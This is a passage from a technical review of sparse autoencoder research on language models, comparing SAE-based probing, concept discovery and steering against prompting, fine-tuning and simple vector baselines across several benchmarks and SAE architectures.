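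Even if an SAE separates concepts perfectly, a probe built on it could fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Suppose the SAE has one latent for dangerous subjects and another for role play. In the training data, the dangerous-subject latent averages 1.0 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on harmless ones, some of which quote dangerous text. The role-play latent averages 0.8 on harmful prompts, because many of the jailbreaks use role play, and 0 on harmless ones. A one-latent probe that selects the latent with the largest difference in means would choose role play (0.8, compared with 0.7 for dangerous subjects) and fail on any jailbreak without it.

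A person reading the latents could discard the latent for role play. Marks considers this a fair test of interpretability, and SHIFT works this way. DeepMind, however, only limited the number of latents its probes used.

Smith and colleagues concede much of this in their post. They are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that spurious cues may have latents as clear as those for the real concept. But they also think the SAEs may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them poorly, and they guess that several of these explanations are true at once.

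Nanda replied to Marks that the probing result was only one of his reasons. SAEs had also failed on other tasks and shown problems such as absorption and missing features, and their few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. He would have been happy with SAE probes that were slightly worse than dense ones, but he took a large gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He also argued that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a tool that can't do it is less useful, even if harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

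Marks's objection is convincing against the sparse probes but weaker against the probe on the reconstruction. That probe could use every latent, so its lower score does not depend on whether classifiers with few concepts generalise better. If the SAE discarded the missing information, that is a fault of the SAE. The loss of about 0.05 is evidence of a moderate fault in this JumpReLU SAE. An L1 or top-k SAE might lose more or less.

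The two sides also disagree about how far the lesson extends beyond SAEs. Marks thinks that when an obvious method without interpretability beats SAEs, this should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. He counts a linear probe as such a method if it is used only as a classifier and its direction is never examined. He thinks poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against SAEs in particular. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but he still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them. The disagreement matters for deciding what to research next, but on either view the dense probe is the better choice for anyone who needs to filter harmful prompts today.

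A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE latent could then match the model's concept closely and still score below a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The dense probe's near-perfect score on unfamiliar datasets shows that the activations contain the benchmark's distinction, but not that the model uses it. The commenter proposed predicting whether the model would refuse, which would test the latents against the model's behaviour instead of human labels.

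### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

In all the experiments with negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, the experimenter chose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better suited to tasks where the goal is to find the concept. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will matter. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that surprising headlines get more clicks.

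Their main evidence is a method by Movva and others for finding out what predicts an outcome, such as how many readers engage with a headline:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, which are vectors that represent their meaning.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis about what affects the outcome.

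The procedure with an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, topic models, counts of short phrases, or the same procedure without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison with several baselines makes this stronger evidence than an appealing example. However, Movva is also a joint first author of the position paper, so replication by an independent group would be useful.

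Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's study of how a language model writes rhymes, in which the researchers used a method closely related to SAEs. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Experiments that intervened on the model supported this.

Faulty latents do less damage when a researcher uses them only as a source of ideas. If a latent for protest headlines misses a third of them, a classifier built on it misses them too. But a researcher who only needs the idea can label every headline for protest directly and test whether the label predicts engagement, so the latent's errors don't affect the test. The researcher may still never see a concept that the SAE failed to represent.

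However, simple methods can also find unknown concepts. Marks points out that semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings, was a good baseline in an auditing game, where teams try to discover what is wrong with a model. Understanding training data without interpretability turned out to be easier than he had realised. Linear probes have also uncovered spurious cues. In the DeepMind study, counting punctuation marks would presumably have revealed that only Alpaca contained questions. Another participant in the discussion thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that work without access to the model's internals or without compute-intensive training beforehand.

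The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is therefore promising, but it varies by task. SAEs beat reasonable baselines at generating hypotheses about labelled texts, while simple search did well in the auditing game. The position paper does not test whether the choice of SAE matters for discovery. It notes that top-k has become a common choice, but groups SAEs with related methods and predicts that the best architecture will change.

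Peng and colleagues have also softened the other half of their claim. An earlier title advised against using SAEs to act on known concepts. In the 2026 conference version, they drop this advice and acknowledge a growing number of positive results on such tasks, especially when cost matters.

Their distinction leaves out the case Marks cares about most, where people know which concept they want to remove, such as gender in the SHIFT experiment, but have no data that isolates it. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one. Marks accepts that the success of word deletion makes the experiment less impressive, but not that it undermines the argument for using interpretability when labels are missing. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since people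 willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could collect suitable data with the same effort.

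## Steering text generation against prompting and simple vectors

In 2024, Anthropic researchers steered a language model by turning up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its answers kept mentioning the bridge. On AxBench, a large 2025 benchmark, steering with SAE latents worked much worse than prompting or fine-tuning, and somewhat worse than steering with the difference between two average activations. Two later papers got far better scores from SAEs by choosing the latents more carefully, but neither reran the fine-tuning and vector baselines under its own conditions, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. AxBench and both later papers used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs for their main results, and none of them compares top-k with L1.

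### Adding a direction or fixing a value

Let h be the activation at some token, d the latent's decoder direction, z the latent's current value and m the highest value it reaches on a large body of text. The experimenter chooses a steering factor α and either adds a fixed multiple of the direction,

h′ = h + αm·d

or clamps the latent to a fixed value, which amounts to

h′ = h + (αm − z)·d

As with ablation, the experimenter adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so clamping changes only the chosen latent. With m = 10 and α = 2, adding the direction always contributes 20 units of it, while clamping contributes 20 units where the latent is off and 14 where its value is already 6.

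Steering by adding a vector requires only a direction, so experimenters can use the same procedure to compare an SAE latent with any other vector. The strength is difficult to choose. In one example, a model continues the words "She saw a" while the experimenter turns up a latent for hair. At low strength, the text is about a woman in the distance, as it would be without steering. At the best strength, the model writes of "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At high strength, it repeats the word "hair" until it reaches the length limit. A test of steering therefore has to measure text quality as well as the presence of the concept, and compare methods with each at its own best strength.

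### The AxBench test

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). They sampled 500 concepts for each of these four model-layer pairs and called the collection Concept500. The concepts are descriptions of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia, most of them written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. They include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

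Each concept is therefore already paired with the latent it was written to describe. The SAE benefits from having a latent for every concept in the test, but it is at a disadvantage when the automatic description is vague or wrong. If a latent described as "rental services" actually promotes words about vehicles, steering with it will produce text about vehicles and score badly, while a prompt will produce text about rental services and score well.

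The other methods learn from labelled examples. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote answers to instructions that worked the concept in, and the model that was to be steered answered other instructions normally. This gave 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. Wu and colleagues used these to fit several alternatives to the SAE:

- a mean-difference vector, which is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones;
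- a linear probe, whose weights serve as the steering direction;
- ReFT-r1, their own method, which learns one direction by training it to detect the concept and to make the model write the positive examples;
- fine-tuning of all the model's weights, and two cheaper forms of it, LoRA (which trains small additions to the weights) and LoReFT (which trains a small edit to the activations).

For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept in its answers, and the researchers put this prompt before each instruction.

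The steering test gives the model ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary user requests. The model answers each one at 14 steering factors, in up to 128 tokens. Five instructions serve to pick the best factor for that concept, and the other five supply the score. GPT-4o mini judges each answer three times, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

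3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33, so a method gains nothing by writing fluently about the concept and ignoring the question. Wu and colleagues tried asking for a single overall rating, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

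In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model compared evolution to an artist working on a sculpture, and the judge rated its response 1, 2 and 2. The model steered with an SAE latent wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants' enthusiasm. The judge rated that response 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

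In a separate detection test, each method scores about 72 passages per concept, and the result is again an AUC. Some negative passages use a related word in another sense, to catch methods that respond only to vocabulary.

### Detection and steering scores

The table averages the results over the four positions. Full fine-tuning took too much compute to run in every setting, so its figure covers only 20 concepts at each layer of the smaller model.

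| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the SAE on about 94% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. The mean difference beat the SAE on only 59%, and most of its lead came from the earlier of the two layers in each model. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference scored 0.158 and the SAE scored 0.140, both very low.

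ReFT-r1 also adds one direction to the activations, but its average score was more than three times the SAE's, so the SAE's weak scores are not due to a limit of steering with a single vector. Besides its labels, ReFT-r1 had the advantage that GPT-4o mini both wrote its training examples and judged the results. It still scored well below prompting on the larger model.

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. One reason may be that a probe's weights have to cancel out irrelevant variation as well as find the concept. Suppose a concept raises the first of two activation entries by 1, while an unrelated factor raises or lowers both entries by the same amount. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction to the activation raises the first entry but also lowers the second,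 which the concept does not affect.

SAE latents showed a similar split between detection and steering. Wu and colleagues used the same 144 examples to select the latent that best separated them. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the original descriptions had often been poor guides to what the latents respond to, but steering did not improve. Better labels can therefore help find a latent that recognises a concept, but that latent may not make the model write about it.

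Wu and colleagues added the latent's direction in these tests. Clamping did worse, with an average of 0.088, although the difference nearly disappeared at layer 31 of the larger model. They also explain that their detection code can't handle top-k SAEs because it computes one latent at a time, while a top-k SAE needs the values of all its latents to find the K largest. Steering with a top-k latent would still be possible, since adding its direction doesn't involve the encoder.

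### Latents that respond and latents that write

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used many of the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to a concept in the input, while others mainly make the model more likely to write particular words, and only the second kind should be good for steering. Automatic descriptions usually come from the texts that activate a latent, so they don't show which kind it is.

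To separate them, Arad and colleagues first multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent would promote if it acted directly on the output. The input score is then the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, they turn the latent up strongly while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. With r as its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, the score is roughly

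(1 − r/V) × p

The output score multiplies a factor based on a token's rank by the token's probability after steering, then subtracts the same product computed before steering, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt. The rank factor is almost 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is essentially the probability of the word the latent promotes most. Computing it takes about six seconds per latent and requires no labelled examples.

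Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Among 100 random latents from every layer of the two Gemma models, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores. One latent at layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Turning it up had no effect until the model's output degenerated into repetitions of "school", as if each word followed "primary". The latent for hair in the earlier example had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

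More recent support for the distinction comes from *From Input to Output*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe both what activates a latent and what it promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 71% of the latents where both were reliable. In their illustration, a latent responds to cats but promotes words like "cute" and "lovely".

Arad and colleagues then dropped the latents with low output scores and counted how often steered text contained the latent's 20 tokens. The count rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 with the strictest filter, while dropping latents at random made no difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether the latent makes those tokens likely. AxBench is a better test because a separate model judges the steered text against the description.

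### How much the filter improves AxBench scores

The next table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. Arad and colleagues measured the results in the first three rows and copied the rest from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
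| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The two- to threefold figure compares the filtered scores with the original AxBench scores. Compared with the unfiltered scores from the same experiment, the strictest filter improved steering by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Most of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31 was therefore already present in the unfiltered scores.

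Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the five answers, then take the harmonic mean of those averages. Suppose one answer is rated 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method scores both answers zero, so their average is zero. Arad and colleagues' method gives average ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. For the same ratings, their method never gives a lower score than AxBench's and often gives a higher one, so the copied baselines are at a disadvantage.

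The filtered SAE scores also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the baseline scores cover all 500. Suppose an SAE scores 0.5 on four concepts out of ten and 0.1 on the other six, while a mean-difference vector scores 0.4 on all ten. The SAE averages 0.26, but filtering out the six low-scoring concepts raises its average to 0.5, above the vector's 0.4, even though the vector is better on those six. A fair comparison would either score the baselines on the same retained concepts or count every dropped concept as a failure for the SAE.

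The evidence for the filter still holds, because filtering raised scores at both layers within a single experiment. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports that choosing latents by a measure of their effect on the output improved steering on three models. There is good evidence that many AxBench latents were poor choices for steering and that experimenters can identify them without labels. The evidence that filtered SAEs match ReFT-r1 or LoRA is much weaker, and even filtered SAEs score only about half as high as prompting.

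### Labelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. The labels are the tags that users put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. A post might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb", for example. The goal is to find latents that match these tags.

For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a latent is active, and the latent "predicts" a tag if that share is above a threshold. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the one with the best match, which they measure with a modified F1 score:

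2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the share of posts that carry the tag. The weight w makes common and rare tags comparable by scoring each as if it appeared on a share π₀ of posts, set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a latent with 80 true positives, 10 false positives and 20 false negatives would have an ordinary F1 of 0.84 but a modified F1 of 0.57. This setting strongly favours latents that rarely fire on posts without the tag.

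They then discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. To steer the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, they clamp the latent on every token at layer 17 or 32, using SAEs with 131,000 latents and an L0 of about 10. Each pair gets 20 instructions and 20 possible strengths. They choose the strength by cross-validation, so that the answers used to pick it don't also count towards the score.

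On several forums, the steering scores came close to the published LoRA scores from AxBench, which are about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the chosen latents nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so the new labels describe fairly accurately what the latents do. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5 overall, although few users would want it.

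As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents labelled with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. The improvement therefore comes from the choice of latents and labels, not from a more generous judge or from clamping.

The judge may have been too strict in places. For example, steering with a "medal" latent turned a tip calculation into muddled text about gold and silver medals, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects more generously than the judge, but the trial showed no clear bias for or against any method.

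The pipeline worked nearly as well without the output score, which is somewhat surprising because selection by activation alone had failed in AxBench, where the latents chosen with labels steered no better than the original ones. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches. Another is that a latent active on a large share of a post's tokens probably represents the post's topic, whereas AxBench judged a latent by its highest value on any token. A latent for a topic may be more likely to steer the model towards that topic than one for a particular word.

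The pipeline has not yet worked on models other than Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with a different family of SAEs. Both the model and the SAEs changed, so either could be the cause.

### Whether steering needs a low L0

The latent descriptions and the choice of latents explain AxBench's poor results better than a high L0 does. AxBench used the SAEs for which Neuronpedia had descriptions, and these have a higher L0 than the ones Jørgensen and Hansen chose for their main experiment. Earlier work had linked interpretability to better steering, especially in JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0. But when Jørgensen and Hansen repeated their experiment with higher-L0 SAEs, the scores changed little.

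*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, steering a model to resist jailbreaks while remaining useful. Across 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer, neither L0 nor reconstruction error was consistently related to the results. The paper suggests that it matters more whether the SAE has useful directions for the task at that layer. Both findings cover only JumpReLU SAEs and a limited range of L0, so an extreme L0 could still worsen the results.

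### Comparing methods that use the same labels

The original case for steering with SAEs was that they need no labels. This is still true of Arad and colleagues' method, whose filter uses only the model and the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, use labels, with at least 50 tagged posts for each tag. That is not far from the 72 positive examples that the supervised methods had in AxBench, and anyone with those posts could compute a mean-difference vector or train a LoRA on them.

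Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare SAE steering with LoRA directly. They took their LoRA scores from AxBench, which used other concepts and layers. Tags such as "baseball" are also simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting scores rose when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to these tags, and LoRA's might well rise too. Their result shows that some latents steer about as well as LoRA did on harder concepts. This is a real improvement on the SAE results in AxBench, but it is not evidence that the labels are better used with an SAE than with LoRA.

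Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, come closer to a fair comparison, because every steering method in their test draws on the same kind of contrasting examples. Four SAE methods each select latents that differ between the positive and negative examples, often a hundred or more, and add up their directions. The baselines are a mean-difference vector and a probe direction. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the range over the four SAE methods:

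| Model and task | No steering | Mean difference | Probe | SAE methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 |
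| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 |

The SAE methods beat the mean-difference vector in five of the six rows and were slightly behind in the other. Some of the larger gains came with lower fluency. The method that picked latents with the largest difference in means reached 59.7% on Llama's sentiment task, but its fluency score was 3.98, compared with 4.37 for the mean-difference vector. Liu and colleagues' own extension, which adds latents with directions similar to those already selected, usually raised success by another one or two points.

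This is the best evidence here that an SAE can make better use of labels than a simple vector, but it covers three tasks, compared with hundreds of concepts in AxBench, and has no prompting or fine-tuning baseline. It also supports a different use of SAEs from the one AxBench tested. A sum of a hundred latents is close to a mean-difference vector with some of the noise filtered out, and is harder to interpret than a single named latent.

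## Steering compared across architectures and sparsity levels

Only one study seems to have compared plain top-k and L1 SAEs on steering at similar L0. The two types scored about equally on randomly chosen latents. When the researchers selected latents for their effect on the model's output, which type scored higher depended on the model and the selection method.

### Ninety SAEs on three models

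In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Xu Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five architectures and six sparsity levels. The models are Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The architectures are L1, top-k, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU. The sparsity levels are target L0 values of 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents and was trained on activations from a middle layer over roughly 500 million tokens.

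L0 matches only approximately between the two architectures. The researchers trained the L1 SAEs with six penalties from 0.012 to 0.060 to cover the same L0 range, and they describe the comparison as between matched sparsity ranks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) criticises a similar practice in the original JumpReLU paper, where choosing the SAEs closest to each target still led to comparisons between quite different sparsities.

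The steering test follows AxBench but uses six steering factors instead of 14. The concepts are descriptions of 100 random latents from the SAE being tested, so each SAE has its own list, and some lists may be easier than others. An architecture with vaguer latents could therefore have an advantage. For example, one L1 latent, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had a steering score of 1.32 out of 2, but almost any text contains such words. With this latent turned up, the model continued "I heard that" with an ordinary remark about The Body Shop opening a new branch. A BatchTopK latent for the symbol pi had a steering score of 0 despite a perfect interpretability score.

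The table gives steering scores averaged over the six sparsity levels. Wang and colleagues do not print scores for each level, so we can't compare the architectures exactly at a single L0.

| Model | L1 | Top-k | BatchTopK | Gated | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.131 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.194 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.113 |

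Top-k and L1 SAEs tie on the smallest model, and top-k scores 0.009 and 0.034 higher on the other two. The paper does not test whether gaps between architectures are significant, and each figure comes from only six SAEs. L1 SAEs beat Gated and JumpReLU SAEs on all three models, whereas in SAEBench they scored lower than both on SCR, TPP and RAVEL. AxBench's JumpReLU results may therefore slightly understate what other SAEs can do, but every score here is far below the 0.894 for prompting in AxBench.

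### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether interpretability predicts steering. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from 15 passages and then predict which of 14 others activate it. Ten of the 14 are random, so always answering "none" would be about 71% accurate if the latent is inactive on all ten. They show the results only as charts. They describe interpretability as highest in SAEs with a low L0, naming top-k, BatchTopK and L1 as examples, and as declining when more latents are active.

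They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores, which compares the SAEs in pairs. Suppose there are four SAEs:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.14 |

They form six pairs. The more interpretable SAE also steers better in four of them (A and B, A and C, A and D, C and D) and worse in the other two (B and C, B and D). The coefficient is

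(agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33

A value of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical, and −1 would mean one is the reverse of the other. The version in the paper also corrects for ties.

Across the 90 real SAEs, which form 4,005 pairs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there are few ties, the two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs. The interval excludes zero, but the link is weak enough that the more interpretable of two SAEs would fairly often be the one that steers worse.

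The researchers also computed the coefficient within groups of similar SAEs, which gave an average of 0.25. The group sizes show that each group holds one design choice fixed while the other two vary, although the paper describes this as varying one choice at a time. For example, the group with an L0 of about 50 has 15 SAEs, covering all five architectures and all three models. Differences between the models could therefore create or hide a link within that group.

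| Architecture | Coefficient | L0 | Coefficient | Model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.36 | 50 | 0.54 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 |
| Top-k | 0.39 | 80 | 0.35 | Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 160 | 0.18 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 |
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | 320 | 0.18 | | |
| Gated | −0.20 | 520 | −0.22 | | |
| | | 820 | −0.05 | | |

The correlation coefficients for L1 and top-k are almost the same. The correlation is strongest in the sparsest SAEs and turns negative (−0.22) at an L0 of 520, but that group has only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

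This study is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that steering may not need a low L0, although they present the two results as contrasting. Interpretability can be a worse guide to steering at high L0 even if the steering itself is no worse.

SAEs with better reconstruction tended to steer slightly worse, with coefficients of −0.24 and −0.20 for two measures of reconstruction. L0 may explain much of this, since raising it improves reconstruction and may make individual latents less useful. Either way, these results give no reason to expect top-k SAEs to steer better because they reconstruct better.

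### Selecting latents by the change in the model's confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to find latents that steer well. They run the model on the neutral words "From my experience," with and without amplifying the latent, and compare the probability p of the most likely next token:

change = log p(before) − log p(after)

If p rises from 0.20 to 0.60, the change is −1.10. If it falls to 0.05, the change is 1.39. Both changes are large in magnitude, so both latents are candidates. Unlike Arad and colleagues' output score, this measure doesn't account for which words become more likely, so a latent that only disrupts the model's output could rank highly. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, because instruction-following ratings stayed close to those for unselected latents.

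The next table gives steering scores after each kind of selection:

| Model and selection | L1 | Top-k | BatchTopK | Gated | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, output score | 0.206 | 0.310 | 0.296 | 0.177 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-2B, confidence | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.516 | 0.303 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, output score | 0.317 | 0.271 | 0.203 | 0.268 | 0.400 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, confidence | 0.364 | 0.325 | 0.464 | 0.395 | 0.448 |
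| Gemma-2-9B, output score | 0.177 | 0.187 | 0.369 | 0.389 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B, confidence | 0.393 | 0.300 | 0.353 | 0.143 | 0.258 |

L1 and top-k each lead in three of the six rows. The largest gap in favour of top-k is 0.104 and the largest in favour of L1 is 0.093, so these results don't support choosing one type over the other for steering.

The paper describes BatchTopK's improvement as the most stable and sizeable. With confidence selection, BatchTopK has the highest score on two of the models. On Gemma-2-9B, L1 is ahead in this table, where BatchTopK scores 0.353, but another chart in the paper gives BatchTopK 0.424 under the same selection method, which would put it first. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which is larger than most of the gaps between L1 and top-k.

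The paper reports that confidence selection improved on selection by output score by 52.52%, but average scores were 41% higher on Gemma-2-2B, 37% higher on Qwen-2.5-3B and 13% higher on Gemma-2-9B. The 52.52 is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The paper also says that confidence selection was consistently better, but output score did better in three of the table's 15 comparisons.

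Even the smaller gains are probably too high. For each SAE, the researchers tested several subsets of latents, some as small as one latent, and kept the one that steered best. This would make even random selection look useful. Suppose 10 of an SAE's 100 latents score 1.0 and the other 90 score 0.05, for an average of 0.145. Testing ten random latents and keeping the best would give a score of 1.0 about two-thirds of the time. The real subsets overlap, which reduces the effect. Still, a fair test would choose the subset on one set of concepts and score it on another. The output-score method had to use the same subset sizes, so the researchers did not choose the best size for it separately.

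After confidence selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell from 0.30 to 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The October 2025 version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gave −0.07, but it used each SAE's percentage gain instead of its steering score. The later figure of 0.08 is better because percentages favour SAEs with low starting scores. An improvement from 0.10 to 0.30 is a 200% gain, while an equal improvement from 0.20 to 0.40 is a 100% gain.

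Top-k SAEs were an exception, with a coefficient after selection of 0.47 (p = 0.008), compared with −0.10 for L1. Interpretability may therefore remain a useful guide to steering for top-k SAEs, but the paper tests 14 groups, and 14 independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about 10% of the time.

Selecting latents directly by interpretability worked poorly. Steering with the most interpretable tenth lowered the average score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen-2.5-3B. The drops may have occurred partly because a precise concept, such as the symbol pi, is harder to work into an answer than a vague one, such as "actions or processes".

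### Other comparisons

Few other studies compare steering across SAE architectures, and none seems to compare top-k with L1 at matched L0. The closest is *AbsTopK*, which compares its own SAE design with top-k and JumpReLU SAEs. An AbsTopK SAE keeps the K latents with the largest absolute values, so a latent can be negative, and one direction can represent two opposites, such as male and female.

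The experimenters steered two models to resist harmful requests. They measured safety with HarmBench and general ability with MMLU, where higher is better on both. Each cell gives the HarmBench score followed by the MMLU score:

| Model and layer | No steering | Top-k | JumpReLU | AbsTopK | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 78.2 / 75.2 | 79.1 / 75.0 | 81.3 / 75.9 | 80.6 / 75.8 |
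| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 17.0 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.0 | 78.5 / 75.7 | 79.0 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 76.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 69.8 / 49.1 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 70.2 / 51.3 | 70.8 / 51.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 16 | 19.0 / 52.2 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 69.8 / 48.2 | 71.7 / 51.0 | 72.0 / 50.8 |

Top-k and JumpReLU score within 1.5 points of each other on HarmBench, with JumpReLU ahead on Qwen and top-k ahead on Gemma. The mean-difference vector beats them on both tests in every row. AbsTopK roughly matches the mean-difference vector, which suggests that allowing negative values may matter more for this task than the choice between top-k and JumpReLU. Top-k and AbsTopK use much the same sparsity rule, so AbsTopK's improvement over top-k is not evidence for top-k over L1.

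### How the training rule can affect steering

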